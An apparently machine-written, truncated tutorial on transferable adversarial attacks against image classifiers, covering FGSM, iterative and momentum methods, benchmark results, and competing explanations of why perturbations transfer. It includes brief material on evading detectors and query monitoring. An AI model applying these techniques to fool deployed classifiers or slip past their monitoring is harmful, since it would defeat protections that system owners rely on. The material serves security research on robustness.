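# Transferable adversarial examples and methods for making adversarial attacks harder to detect

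## What is a transferable adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has deliberately made small changes so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the usual example, brightening some pixels of a photograph by a few levels and darkening others causes an image classifier to mislabel an animal it had labelled correctly, while a person sees the same animal in both versions. The difference between the altered input and the original is called the perturbation, written δ.

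An attacker can compute a perturbation on one model, called the surrogate model, and use it against another, called the victim model. A perturbation that fools the surrogate often fools the victim too, even when the two have different architectures and were trained on different data. This tendency, called transferability, worries security researchers because an attacker can do all the preparation on a private model, without accessing the victim until the attack itself.

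### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers (one per colour channel of each pixel, or one per time step of a recording), and returns a probability for each possible label. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called parameters, which are fixed by the time anyone attacks it.

The loss L(x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on x when the correct label is y. It is usually the cross-entropy loss, which for a single correct label is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives that label. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%.

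The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL, has one entry for each coordinate of x, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that coordinate increases. Backpropagation computes this gradient as well as the gradient with respect to the parameters, which training uses to lower the loss. An attack keeps the parameters fixed and uses ∇ₓL to change the input so that the loss rises.

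### The attack as an optimisation problem

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which gave adversarial examples their name, looked for the smallest perturbation that would make a network output a chosen wrong label. Most later work instead limits the size of the perturbation and looks for the most damaging one within that limit.

$$\max_{\delta} \; L(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every coordinate } i$$

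Here ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any single pixel or time step. This is an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack must make the model output a chosen wrong label, so it lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this maximisation part of a larger problem, in which the defender picks parameters that keep the worst-case loss low. Attacks can therefore also be used to measure robustness, but a failed attack is good evidence of robustness only if the attack is strong. They also noted that limiting the change to each pixel is only one way to express "looks the same to a person", and left richer notions of similarity to future research.

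For a network the maximisation has no exact solution, but a crude approximation goes a long way. Over a small enough region the loss behaves almost like a straight-line function of the input, so that L(x+δ, y) is roughly L(x, y) plus the sum of each gradient entry times the matching entry of δ. With every δᵢ capped at ε, the way to make that sum largest is to move each coordinate by the full ε in the direction of its gradient entry's sign. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named this one-step recipe the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

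$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

Taking the sign of the gradient discards the size of each entry, so a pixel that barely affects the loss changes as much as one that affects it a lot. This is because the cap applies to each pixel separately, so changing one pixel less would not allow another to change more.

### A linear example

The following example shows why such small changes can affect a classifier's answer. The classifier multiplies each of 1,000 coordinates by a weight, adds the products to get a score, and answers "yes" when the score is above zero. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, ε is 0.1, and one input has a score of 0.6.

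The attacker lowers each coordinate with a positive weight by 0.1 and raises each coordinate with a negative weight by 0.1. Each change lowers the score by only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, but the 1,000 changes together lower it by 1.0, from 0.6 to −0.4, which changes the model's answer. In general, the score shifts by ε·m·n, where ε is the size of the change to each coordinate, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of coordinates. The shift therefore grows with n even when ε stays the same. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates.

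Random noise of the same size has almost no effect here. If each coordinate moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.03. Adversarial changes do damage because they align with the weights.

For a linear classifier, FGSM is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model, which is linear in this sense, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on FGSM images with ε = 0.25, where pixel values range from 0 (blank paper) to 1 (full ink).

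They also argued, less convincingly, that deep networks are vulnerable because these networks also behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by counting the linear pieces that a network's output passes through along a straight line from an input. The linear explanation predicts that the clean input and its adversarial version lie on the same piece, but the FGSM direction crossed more pieces than a random direction did. This result contradicts the assumption that one linear approximation stays accurate across the whole step. It does not affect the arithmetic of the example or the fact that FGSM works.

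### Taking the step in pieces

If the gradient changes along the way, the obvious remedy is to move a little, compute it again, and repeat. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced this as the "basic iterative method". Most later papers call it the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM):

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big\}$$

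Here α is the step size, and Clip moves any coordinate that is more than ε from its original value, or outside the valid range of pixel values, to the nearest permitted value. Kurakin and colleagues used a step size of one brightness level out of 255 and took 20 steps for a budget of 16 levels. In their tests on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the iterative method fooled the network more often than the one-step method for budgets below 48 levels. Its perturbations were also finer and left the picture intact, whereas large one-step perturbations made images unrecognisable even to people.

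*Torchattacks* (2020), a software library of attacks, implements projected gradient descent (PGD) as I-FGSM with a random start: it first adds uniform random noise of up to ε to each coordinate and then proceeds as I-FGSM does. "Projected" refers to the return to the permitted region after each step, which for a per-coordinate cap is just clipping. Some papers call any multi-step attack of this type PGD.

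PGD's random start lets a tester run the attack many times on one input. Mądry and colleagues ran it 100,000 times on each of several images, and the runs ended at many different points but with very similar loss values. From this, they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does. The conjecture concerns attacks on a model whose gradients the attacker can compute. A high loss on a surrogate does not guarantee that an input will fool the victim.

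### What the attacker can see

FGSM and its iterated forms use the gradient, which can't be computed without the model's parameters. An attack is white-box if the attacker has the victim model's parameters and black-box otherwise. A black-box attacker can proceed in two quite different ways.

One way to attack the victim model is to query it with many slightly different inputs and use its answers to guide the search for an adversarial one. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides these query-based attacks into score-based ones, which use the victim's numerical outputs, and decision-based ones, which use only the final label. The other way is to compute the perturbation on a surrogate model with white-box methods, then transfer the finished input to the victim. A pure transfer attack requires no queries to the victim.

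Experiments described as "black-box" differ in what they assume the attacker knows. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) assumes the attacker knows nothing about the victim's architecture, training or data. Mądry and colleagues allow the transfer attacker to know the training set and roughly what the architecture is, which Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, would call "grey-box". Much research on transfer is closer to grey-box than the term "black-box" suggests, because the surrogate and the victims are trained on the same set of labels, often with the same pictures.

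Transferred attacks are normally weaker than white-box attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained networks to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Their best network was 46% accurate against the strongest white-box attack they tried and 64% accurate against transferred attacks.

### How researchers found transfer

Szegedy and colleagues discovered transfer while testing whether adversarial examples were specific to a single network. They split MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, into two halves and trained small networks on each. For each network, they computed the smallest perturbations that made it misclassify every test image, then ran the perturbed images through the other networks.

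The effect was real but weak. Images computed for one network raised the error rate of a second network, which had different layer sizes but was trained on the same half of the data, to 26.2%. A network trained on the other half got only 5.9% wrong, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same strength. Enlarging the same perturbations from a standard deviation of about 0.06 to 0.1, on pixel values from 0 to 1, raised these two error rates to 98% and 43%, while noise of the new strength still caused errors of under 3%. Perturbations therefore transfer much better when they are larger than the minimum needed to fool the network they were computed for, and later transfer research allows fairly large ones for this reason.

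Goodfellow and colleagues offered the first explanation the following year, that models trained for the same task end up with similar weights. Two papers by Nicolas Papernot and co-authors then used transfer to attack models. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) assumes an attacker who can see only the labels that a remote victim model returns. The attacker uses those labels to train a surrogate model from scratch on artificial inputs, then computes adversarial examples on the surrogate. A network hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of these examples. The method is a hybrid, since it queries the victim to build the surrogate and relies on transfer only for the final attack.

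Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measured transfer between different types of model, again on handwritten digits. Transfer was strong but uneven. A decision tree, which classifies by a sequence of yes-or-no tests, misclassified 87.42% of the examples computed on a logistic regression model and at least 47.20% of those computed on any other type. A deep neural network was the most resistant, misclassifying at most 38.27% of the examples computed on any type of model, including a neural network. Most of these perturbations were large by later standards. Those computed on the neural network could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the full range from black to white, about four times the limit now usual for photographs.

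### The standard image test

Attacks multiplied after 2016, and comparing them requires a common set-up. Wang and colleagues use a typical one in their benchmark of over a hundred transfer attacks. Many of the figures in later sections come from that benchmark.

The images are 1,000 "ImageNet-compatible" photographs, which show the same categories as ImageNet but aren't part of it. They come from a contest at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the organisers gathered pictures absent from public datasets, labelled them with an existing classifier, and checked the labels by hand. The surrogate is ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network (a design that scans an image with small learned filters). The attack can change each pixel value by at most ε = 16/255, or 16 of the 255 brightness steps. An untargeted attack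 takes 10 steps of 1.6/255 each, so a pixel value reaches the limit only if every step moves it in the same direction.

Kurakin and colleagues kept the budget at 16 levels or fewer in most of their experiments because such changes looked to them like slight noise, if they were visible at all. The 2017 contest then used budgets from 4 to 16, according to *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), which describes the winning attacks. Researchers still use 16. For example, *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports results at 16/255 with a ResNet-50 surrogate, though it also tries budgets from 2/255 to 32/255.

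The attack success rate is the share of altered images that a model gets wrong. Wang and colleagues average it over 13 models: four convolutional networks, four vision transformers (a newer design that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another), and five defences. One of the 13 is ResNet-50, the surrogate itself. Its figure measures white-box success, and it has no business in an average of transfer. Separating it out from their published results gives this:

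| Attack success rate (%) | FGSM | I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | 49.2 | 99.6 |
| Three other convolutional networks | 45.2 | 29.3 |
| Four vision transformers | 16.0 | 12.3 |
| Five defences | 28.9 | 24.6 |
| Average of all 13 | 30.3 | 27.7 |
| Average without the surrogate | 28.7 | 21.7 |

For I-FGSM, the correction lowers the published figure from 27.7% to about 21.7%. This is a larger drop than for FGSM, so FGSM's lead grows from under 3 points to 7. I-FGSM fools the model used to craft the examples almost every time, but it fools other models less often than FGSM, which takes only a single step. Much of the research on transfer is an attempt to fix this.

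Even the corrected average probably overstates the attacks' success, because it counts images the model got wrong before anyone altered them. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing adversarial examples on human viewers, avoids the 2017 images partly because of this problem and partly because some of them have watermarks or already look edited. The problem probably affects the benchmark's results for the defence based on adversarial training (training on adversarial examples). That defence gets 39.7% of images wrong under I-FGSM and 40.0% under FGSM, and most of the other gradient-based attacks in the benchmark come within four points of that. Because the error rate changes so little from one attack to another, it is more likely to reflect the model's ordinary mistakes.

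*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) instead defines a "fooling rate" as the share of examples that fool the victim among those that fooled the surrogate. This makes little difference for I-FGSM, since nearly every example fools the surrogate, ResNet-50. For FGSM, about half of the examples are excluded, so the two rates are not interchangeable.

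### Two meanings of "hard to detect"

Concealment, how hard an attack is to notice, means one thing when a person is looking and another when software is.

The budget ε is a rough attempt at the first. It limits the largest change to any pixel, but people do not see pixels one at a time, and 16 levels of speckle are easier to spot on a clear sky than in foliage. *Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared 20 attacks using 24 numerical measures of image similarity or quality and a survey with more than 30,000 human judgements. Some of the measures were useful guides, but their scores still differed considerably from what people noticed.

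The second meaning concerns detectors, programs that decide whether an input has been altered. A detector reads exact pixel values, so it may catch a pattern of single brightness steps that no viewer could see, yet it may miss a change that people see at once if that change falls outside what it checks. A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate, the share of clean inputs that the detector wrongly flags, because a detector that flags every input catches every attack but is useless.

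Software can also monitor the attacker's behaviour instead of the input. Papernot, Jha and colleagues noted that large numbers of queries are easy to detect, and designed their method to need fewer. An attacker who transfers examples from a ready-made surrogate model sends the victim no trial inputs for such monitoring to detect.

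## Why does a perturbation made for one model fool another?

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed early on that adversarial examples transfer because models trained for the same task end up with similar weights. Extending the linear example from the previous section shows how similar the weights have to be.

That classifier had 1,000 weights of +0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker who moved every coordinate by 0.1 lowered its score by 1.0. Suppose it is the surrogate, and the victim is another linear classifier with weights of the same size, whose signs match the surrogate's on a fraction p of the coordinates. Each change lowers the victim's score by 0.001 where the signs match and raises it by 0.001 where they don't, so the score falls by p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 in total.

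If the victim gives the clean input a score of 0.3, the attack works at p = 0.7, where the score falls by 0.4, and fails at p = 0.6, where it falls by only 0.2. The attack breaks even at p = 0.65, so it can succeed even when the two models disagree on about a third of the coordinates. A bigger budget makes up for weaker agreement. At p = 0.6, for example, doubling ε to 0.2 doubles the fall to 0.4. This fits what Szegedy and colleagues saw when they enlarged their perturbations. At p = 0.5, no budget is large enough because the changes cancel exactly.

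### Gradient alignment

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, but over a short distance its gradient plays the same role. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, used this to work out how much of an attack's effect carries over. In the simplest version of their derivation, the attacker limits the overall length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) instead of capping each coordinate. The most damaging perturbation of length ε then points along the surrogate's gradient, and it raises the victim's loss by about

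$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon \, \lVert g \rVert \cos\theta$$

where g is the victim's gradient at the clean input, ‖g‖ is its length, and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. If the surrogate and the victim are the same model, the cosine is 1 and the formula gives the white-box result. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box effect that transfers. This quantity is called gradient alignment, and in the linear example it equals 2p − 1. A cap on each coordinate changes the exact expression, but it still measures how far the two gradients agree.

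Alignment depends on both models, but ‖g‖ depends only on the victim, so a victim with large gradients is easy to fool with tiny changes, whatever the surrogate. Demontis and colleagues added a quantity that depends only on the surrogate, which is how much its loss at a given point varies when it is retrained on a new sample of the same kind of data. If the loss varies a lot, the attacker may find a maximum that exists only in that surrogate.

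They tested this on handwritten 8s and 9s, using separate sets of 5,900 images to train the surrogates and the victims. For each of several learning methods, they trained a simple version, which strong regularisation kept smooth, and a more complex version with little or no regularisation. The simple versions were harder to fool as victims and, on average, better as surrogates. Attacks made on them transferred about as well when they were trained on only a fifth of the surrogate data. Alignment, measured on clean images, correlated with the ratio between the victim's error under transferred attacks and its error under white-box attacks. The drawback of simple surrogates was that the attacker needed larger perturbations to fool them. A second test, on Android malware, confirmed the main results.

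The instability of surrogates may also explain why I-FGSM transferred worse than FGSM in the benchmark. I-FGSM takes ten steps instead of one, so it has more chances to fit details of the surrogate's loss that other models don't share. Some of the penalty terms in a later section therefore steer the attack towards flat maxima, where the loss stays high around the adversarial example.

Alignment does not fully explain transfer. The formula assumes that the loss is close to a straight line over the whole perturbation, which is doubtful for deep networks and budgets of 16/255. It also doesn't apply to victims without gradients. In the 8s-and-9s test, small transferred perturbations fooled random forests, which are collections of decision trees. Demontis and colleagues found, for example, a tree that checked whether one pixel was brighter than 0.002. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to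 0.028, which was enough to change the answer. Brittle thresholds like this probably help explain why decision trees did so badly in Papernot and colleagues' earlier comparison.

An attacker also can't measure alignment without the victim's gradients. Gu and colleagues describe a more direct measure that also requires them. It divides the transferred perturbation's effect on the victim's output by the effect of a perturbation computed on the victim itself. Both measures are tools for studying transfer after an attack.

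### Shared adversarial subspaces

The gradient is the best single direction for an attack, but many others also work. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many mutually perpendicular directions would each fool a model on a given input. They reasoned that the more such directions two models have, the more likely they are to share some.

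The method of Tramèr and colleagues relies on a limit to how closely a set of perpendicular directions can align with the gradient. If the loss is roughly linear, a direction whose cosine with the gradient is α achieves a fraction α of the largest possible rise in loss. The squares of these cosines add up to at most 1 for any set of perpendicular directions, so at most 1/α² of them can each reach at least α. They proved that an attacker can always find that many, rounded down and limited to the number of coordinates. For example, if a fifth of the maximum rise is enough to change the model's answer, the attacker can find 25 perpendicular directions that each change it.

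On handwritten digits, they found an average of about 44 such directions for one fully connected network, and about 25 of them also fooled a deeper one. For two convolutional networks, they found only 15, of which about 2 transferred. Both experiments allowed perturbations of length 5, which is a change of 0.18 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, when spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels. That is almost three times the 16/255 now usual for photographs, so the high counts for the fully connected pair are weak evidence about small perturbations on modern image models. The drop to about 2 for the convolutional pair suggests that the shared part of the space can be narrow.

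The same researchers also measured the distance between two models' decision boundaries, where a model's answer switches from one label to another. Moving from a test digit in the adversarial direction, they crossed the first neural network's boundary after an average distance of 1.64. The boundary of a second, undefended network was about 0.32 away from that point, so a perturbation slightly larger than the minimum would usually cross both. Adversarial training of the second network widened the gap only to 0.63. For most pairs of models, they found the same pattern in random directions and in the direction of the nearest digit with a different label.

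One of their attacks used no surrogate. It moved each test digit a distance of 4 towards the wrong class, parallel to the line between the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7.

| Model | Accuracy on clean digits (%) | Accuracy on shifted digits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2 | 39 |
| Quadratic (also uses products of pairs of pixels) | 99.3 | 51 |
| Fully connected network | 99.3 | 43 |
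| Convolutional network | 99.9 | 76 |

Random guessing would score 50%. Some of the shifted digits show a faint trace of the other numeral, but a person can still read them. The perturbation came from the data alone and still fooled four kinds of model, so at least some transfer comes from the models' training data, not from similarities in how they were built.

Two models can be accurate and easy to fool without sharing adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this by altering two central pixels in every image of a 3 or a 7, so that their values had opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. A linear model can't use this clue, because neither pixel alone is related to the label. A quadratic model can multiply the two values and use the sign of the product to tell the digits apart. Before the change, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the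 two models. Afterwards, ordinary perturbations still fooled the linear model, and changing whether the two signs matched fooled the quadratic one, but neither attack worked on the other model.

### Predictive but fragile features

The artificial clue in that experiment is an extreme case of something that Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, believe is common in real data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst permitted change:

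$$\text{useful: } \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,y\, f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\quad \text{robustly useful: } \; \mathbb{E}\,\big[\min_{\delta}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\,\big] > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but a small perturbation can make it indicate the wrong one. For example, a sum of thousands of tiny brightness differences between cats and dogs might predict the label very well, yet an attacker could reverse it by changing each pixel slightly. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. Two models trained on similar data would therefore learn many of the same non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses those features would fool both.

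To test whether adversarial perturbations contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set from CIFAR-10 in which almost every label looked wrong. For each photograph, they chose a new class, added a small perturbation that made a standard network output that class, and relabelled the photograph to match. A picture of a dog, for instance, still looked like a dog but carried a perturbation towards "cat" and the label "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

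When they chose the new classes at random, the network got 63.3% of the test photographs right, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. Gabriel Goh pointed out that traces of the visible features could leak into such a data set and account for a small part of this accuracy. The other version of the experiment avoided this problem by using a fixed rule to assign the new classes, so that every dog, say, was labelled a cat. A network that learned from the visible features would then call every dog in the test set a cat and get nearly everything wrong. The accuracy was still 43.7%, so the network must have learned something from the perturbations that also helps to classify ordinary photographs.

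This is strong evidence that adversarial perturbations contain predictive patterns, but the evidence that these patterns cause transfer is weaker. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule data set, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from it were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the ResNet-50, as their theory predicts. But this result rests on five data points, and some other resemblance to a ResNet-50 might both help an architecture learn from that network's perturbations and make it easier to fool.

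Preetum Nakkiran replied by constructing adversarial examples that are simply errors of one model. They fool that model but do not transfer, and a network trained on them with their wrong labels does not learn to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and that their experiments don't rule out other causes of adversarial vulnerability. His examples contradict the broad reading of their title, that all adversarial examples are features, but they support the explanation of transfer, because the perturbations that failed to transfer were also useless for training a new network.

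### Superposition

A more recent explanation starts from how networks store features instead of which features the data contain. Many researchers who study the inside of networks think of a layer's activity as a sum of directions, one for each feature that is present. A layer with d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. It can hold more features than that if their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. The cost is interference. If the directions vᵢ have length 1 and feature i is active with strength aᵢ, a later layer that reads off feature j gets

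$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

On ordinary inputs few features are active at once, so the sum on the right stays small, but an attacker can make it large. If 50 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, activating each at a strength of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the reading. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear example, with features in place of pixels.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) tested what this implies for transfer in toy networks. Each input contained pieces of evidence for several classes, and the correct answer was the class with the most total evidence. The network had to compress the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes, such as two dimensions for seven classes. Because the task is simple arithmetic, the researchers could recompute the correct answer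 after every perturbation and count only genuine errors.

The experiments varied how the evidence for different classes occurred together, which changed the arrangement of the class directions in the networks. For each kind of data, they compared 45 pairs of networks that differed only in their random initialization.

| How evidence for different classes occurred | Resulting arrangement of class directions | Transfer rate (%) |
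|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring classes on a ring tended to appear together | Nearly the same in every network | 98 |
| Classes appeared in pairs | Partly the same | 33 |
| Independently | Different from one network to the next | 5 |

The PGD perturbations also closely matched the directions predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92. When the narrow layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the overlaps disappeared and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

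These results come from networks in which the narrow layer is the only possible source of failure, and the evidence from image classifiers is less clear. Stevinson and colleagues trained small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and used the overlaps between class directions in the last layer to predict which other classes' scores a perturbation would raise or lower. With a two-dimensional layer before the output, the predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual attacks, but the network classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly. With ten dimensions for the ten classes, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. These overlaps therefore explain little about attacks on a network without such a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

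Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and consider superposition a possible primary cause. They used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break a layer's activity into separate features, to count the active features in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. In the network's last main stage, clean images activated about 126 features on average, FGSM images 128 and PGD images 351. One would expect a large jump if PGD works through interference. But the jump does little to explain transfer, because the number of extra features seems to rise with an attack's white-box strength.

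### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

Networks trained from different random starting points usually end up with different internal coordinates, even if they behave almost identically. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) uses a short proof to show what this means for an attacker who directly changes a network's internal activity, or representation, instead of its input.

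Take a network that turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a list of H numbers, and computes its output as the weighted sum w·φ(x). Build a second network by applying an invertible matrix Q to the internal coordinates, and compensate for it in the weights:

$$\tilde{\varphi}(x) = Q^{-1}\varphi(x), \qquad \tilde{w} = Q^{\top} w$$

The two changes cancel, since w̃·φ̃(x) = wᵀQQ⁻¹φ(x) = w·φ(x). The networks therefore give the same output on every input, including perturbed ones, so any input-space attack, meaning one that changes x, has the same effect on both.

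A representation-space attack adds a perturbation δ to φ(x) itself. This changes the first network's output by w·δ and the second's by w·(Qδ), which is generally a different amount. For example, suppose H is 2 and w = (1, 0), so the first network uses only the first internal coordinate, and the attacker adds to that coordinate. If Q is a quarter turn, the second network uses only the second coordinate, so the attack doesn't change its output.

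With more dimensions, a random rotation almost always has a similar effect. Gupta and colleagues took the strongest perturbation of a given length against the first network and calculated the fraction R of its effect that carries over when Q is a random rotation or reflection. R is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. It averages zero, and its typical size is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

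For H = 512, this is about 3.5%. Half the time, this small effect has the opposite sign and pushes the second network's output away from what the attacker wants. The proof also shows that at 512 dimensions, the probability that more than 20% of the effect carries over, in either direction, is under one in 10,000.

To check this on real networks, they trained ten ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed, each to about 95% accuracy. They then searched for a single perturbation that would turn 20 images of one class into another chosen class, using up to seven of the networks as surrogates. Perturbations applied to the pixels worked on the remaining networks about as well as on the surrogates, or slightly less well. Perturbations applied to an internal layer fooled the surrogates but largely failed on the other networks, even with a larger budget or more surrogates.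 The exception was the first layer, where attacks sometimes transferred partially, perhaps because the networks' representations had not yet diverged much.

The proof assumes that the two networks compute the same function, which already guarantees that an input-space attack on one will work on the other. Real networks agree on most natural images but may disagree on perturbed ones, as the linear and quadratic models did when the two pixels were altered. The ResNet-18 test is also an easy case for input-space transfer, because every network had the same architecture and training data. The finding about internal layers is more informative, but it doesn't apply to attacks that use a surrogate's internal layers to compute a perturbation and then add it to the input, as many transfer methods do.

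Stevinson and colleagues proved that rotating all of a network's feature directions together leaves its best input perturbations unchanged. This is consistent with the toy experiments on superposition, where transfer depended on internal geometry. Input-space attacks depend on the angles between features within each network, and a rotation preserves those angles. A representation-space attack also needs the two networks to use the same coordinates.

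### Where the accounts conflict

If two models' gradients point in similar directions, small perturbations will transfer between them, whatever the reason for the similarity. Gradient alignment is therefore compatible with the other explanations. Researchers disagree about why gradients align, and the main proposed causes are the data and the way networks compress it.

If shared non-robust features are the reason, changing the data should change the attacks. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images so that they mostly contained features used by an adversarially trained network, and ordinary training on these images produced a much more robust model. If superposition is the reason, giving a network more room to represent features should make it less vulnerable, even when the data stay the same. That worked in toy networks, but Gorton and Lewis note that there is no method for controlling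 superposition in real networks, so no one has run the equivalent test on photographs.

The simplest version of the data explanation does not easily account for the toy networks trained on independent evidence. They learned the same task from the same kind of data, relied on the same evidence and were over 95% accurate, yet only 5% of attacks transferred between them, so sharing useful features was not enough for most attacks to transfer. In favor of the data explanation, the shift between average digits worked against four kinds of model, although it was made without knowing how those models stored information.

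The relabelling experiment can't settle the matter because both sides can explain it. Ilyas and colleagues hold that the perturbations contain real patterns from the new class. Gorton and Lewis suggest that they contain interfering combinations of useful internal features, which another network can learn from. On their reading, a feature's fragility depends on how a network stores it and is not a fixed property of the data.

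The accounts also seem to make opposite predictions about weight decay, a common form of regularisation that keeps a network's weights small. When Demontis and colleagues increased it in a network trained on 8s and 9s, the gradients became shorter and attacks caused fewer errors. Stevinson and colleagues warn that weight decay could make networks more vulnerable, because it reduces the number of dimensions they use. In their vision transformers, raising it from 0.1 to 2.0 cut that number from 29 to 6. Interference also became a better predictor of the form attacks took, with the correlation between predicted and actual attacks rising from 0.14 to 0.79. However, this correlation doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. Demontis and colleagues did measure errors, so their result is the better guide for now, although it comes from a far smaller network and a much easier task.

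## How do changes to the gradient improve transfer?

In the standard test, I-FGSM fools its surrogate, ResNet-50, on 99.6% of images but fools the other 12 models on an average of only 21.7%. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* compares this to overfitting, where a network fits its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. The attack's perturbation corresponds to the network's parameters, and the surrogate corresponds to the training data.

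The problem grows with the number of steps. In the same paper's experiments, which used the convolutional network Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the attack success rate on a related network, Inception-v4, fell gradually from 28.2% after one step to 22.8% after ten.

Most methods for improving transfer adapt a standard way to prevent overfitting when training networks, such as using a steadier optimiser, randomly altering the training images or adding more data.

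### Momentum

I-FGSM forgets each gradient as soon as it has taken a step. The momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM), which won the 2017 contest, keeps a running total g and follows its sign instead:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(x_t, y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big\}$$

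The denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Dividing by it stops a step with an unusually large gradient from dominating the total. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total is kept at each step. With μ = 0 the method is I-FGSM, and with μ = 1, the usual choice, it adds up all the gradients so far.

Suppose the normalised gradients for one pixel over three steps are +0.5, −0.4 and +0.5. I-FGSM raises the pixel, lowers it and raises it again, so the pixel ends up one step above where it started. With μ = 1, the running totals are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.6. They never turn negative, so MI-FGSM raises the pixel three times. With μ = 0.5 the second total would be −0.15, and the attack would reverse as I-FGSM does. (In a real photograph the normalised values are far smaller, but only the sign of the total matters.)

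Momentum raised the attack success rate on Inception-v4 from 22.8% to 48.8% when the adversarial examples were made on Inception-v3. In the standard test, it raised the published average success rate from 27.7% to 38.3%, or from 21.7% to 33.1% when the surrogate is excluded from the average. It requires no extra gradient computations.

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* suggests two reasons for the improvement. A steadier direction may carry the attack past small regions where only the surrogate makes a mistake. Pixels that stop moving back and forth may also travel further, which makes the perturbation larger overall, although no pixel changes by more than ε. Szegedy and colleagues found that larger perturbations transfer better, but size can't be the whole explanation, because FGSM moves practically every pixel by the full ε and its success rate averages only 28.7% on models other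 than the surrogate.

A small variation, NI-FGSM, computes the gradient at the point where the accumulated momentum would take the image, instead of at the image itself. This raises the published average slightly, to 40.0%.

### Variance tuning

Momentum averages gradients along the path that the attack has already taken. Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, also use gradients from points around that path. At each step, they make N = 20 copies of the current image and change every pixel in each copy by a random amount of up to 1.5ε, or 24 brightness levels. They then calculate how far the average gradient of the copies differs from the gradient of the image itself:

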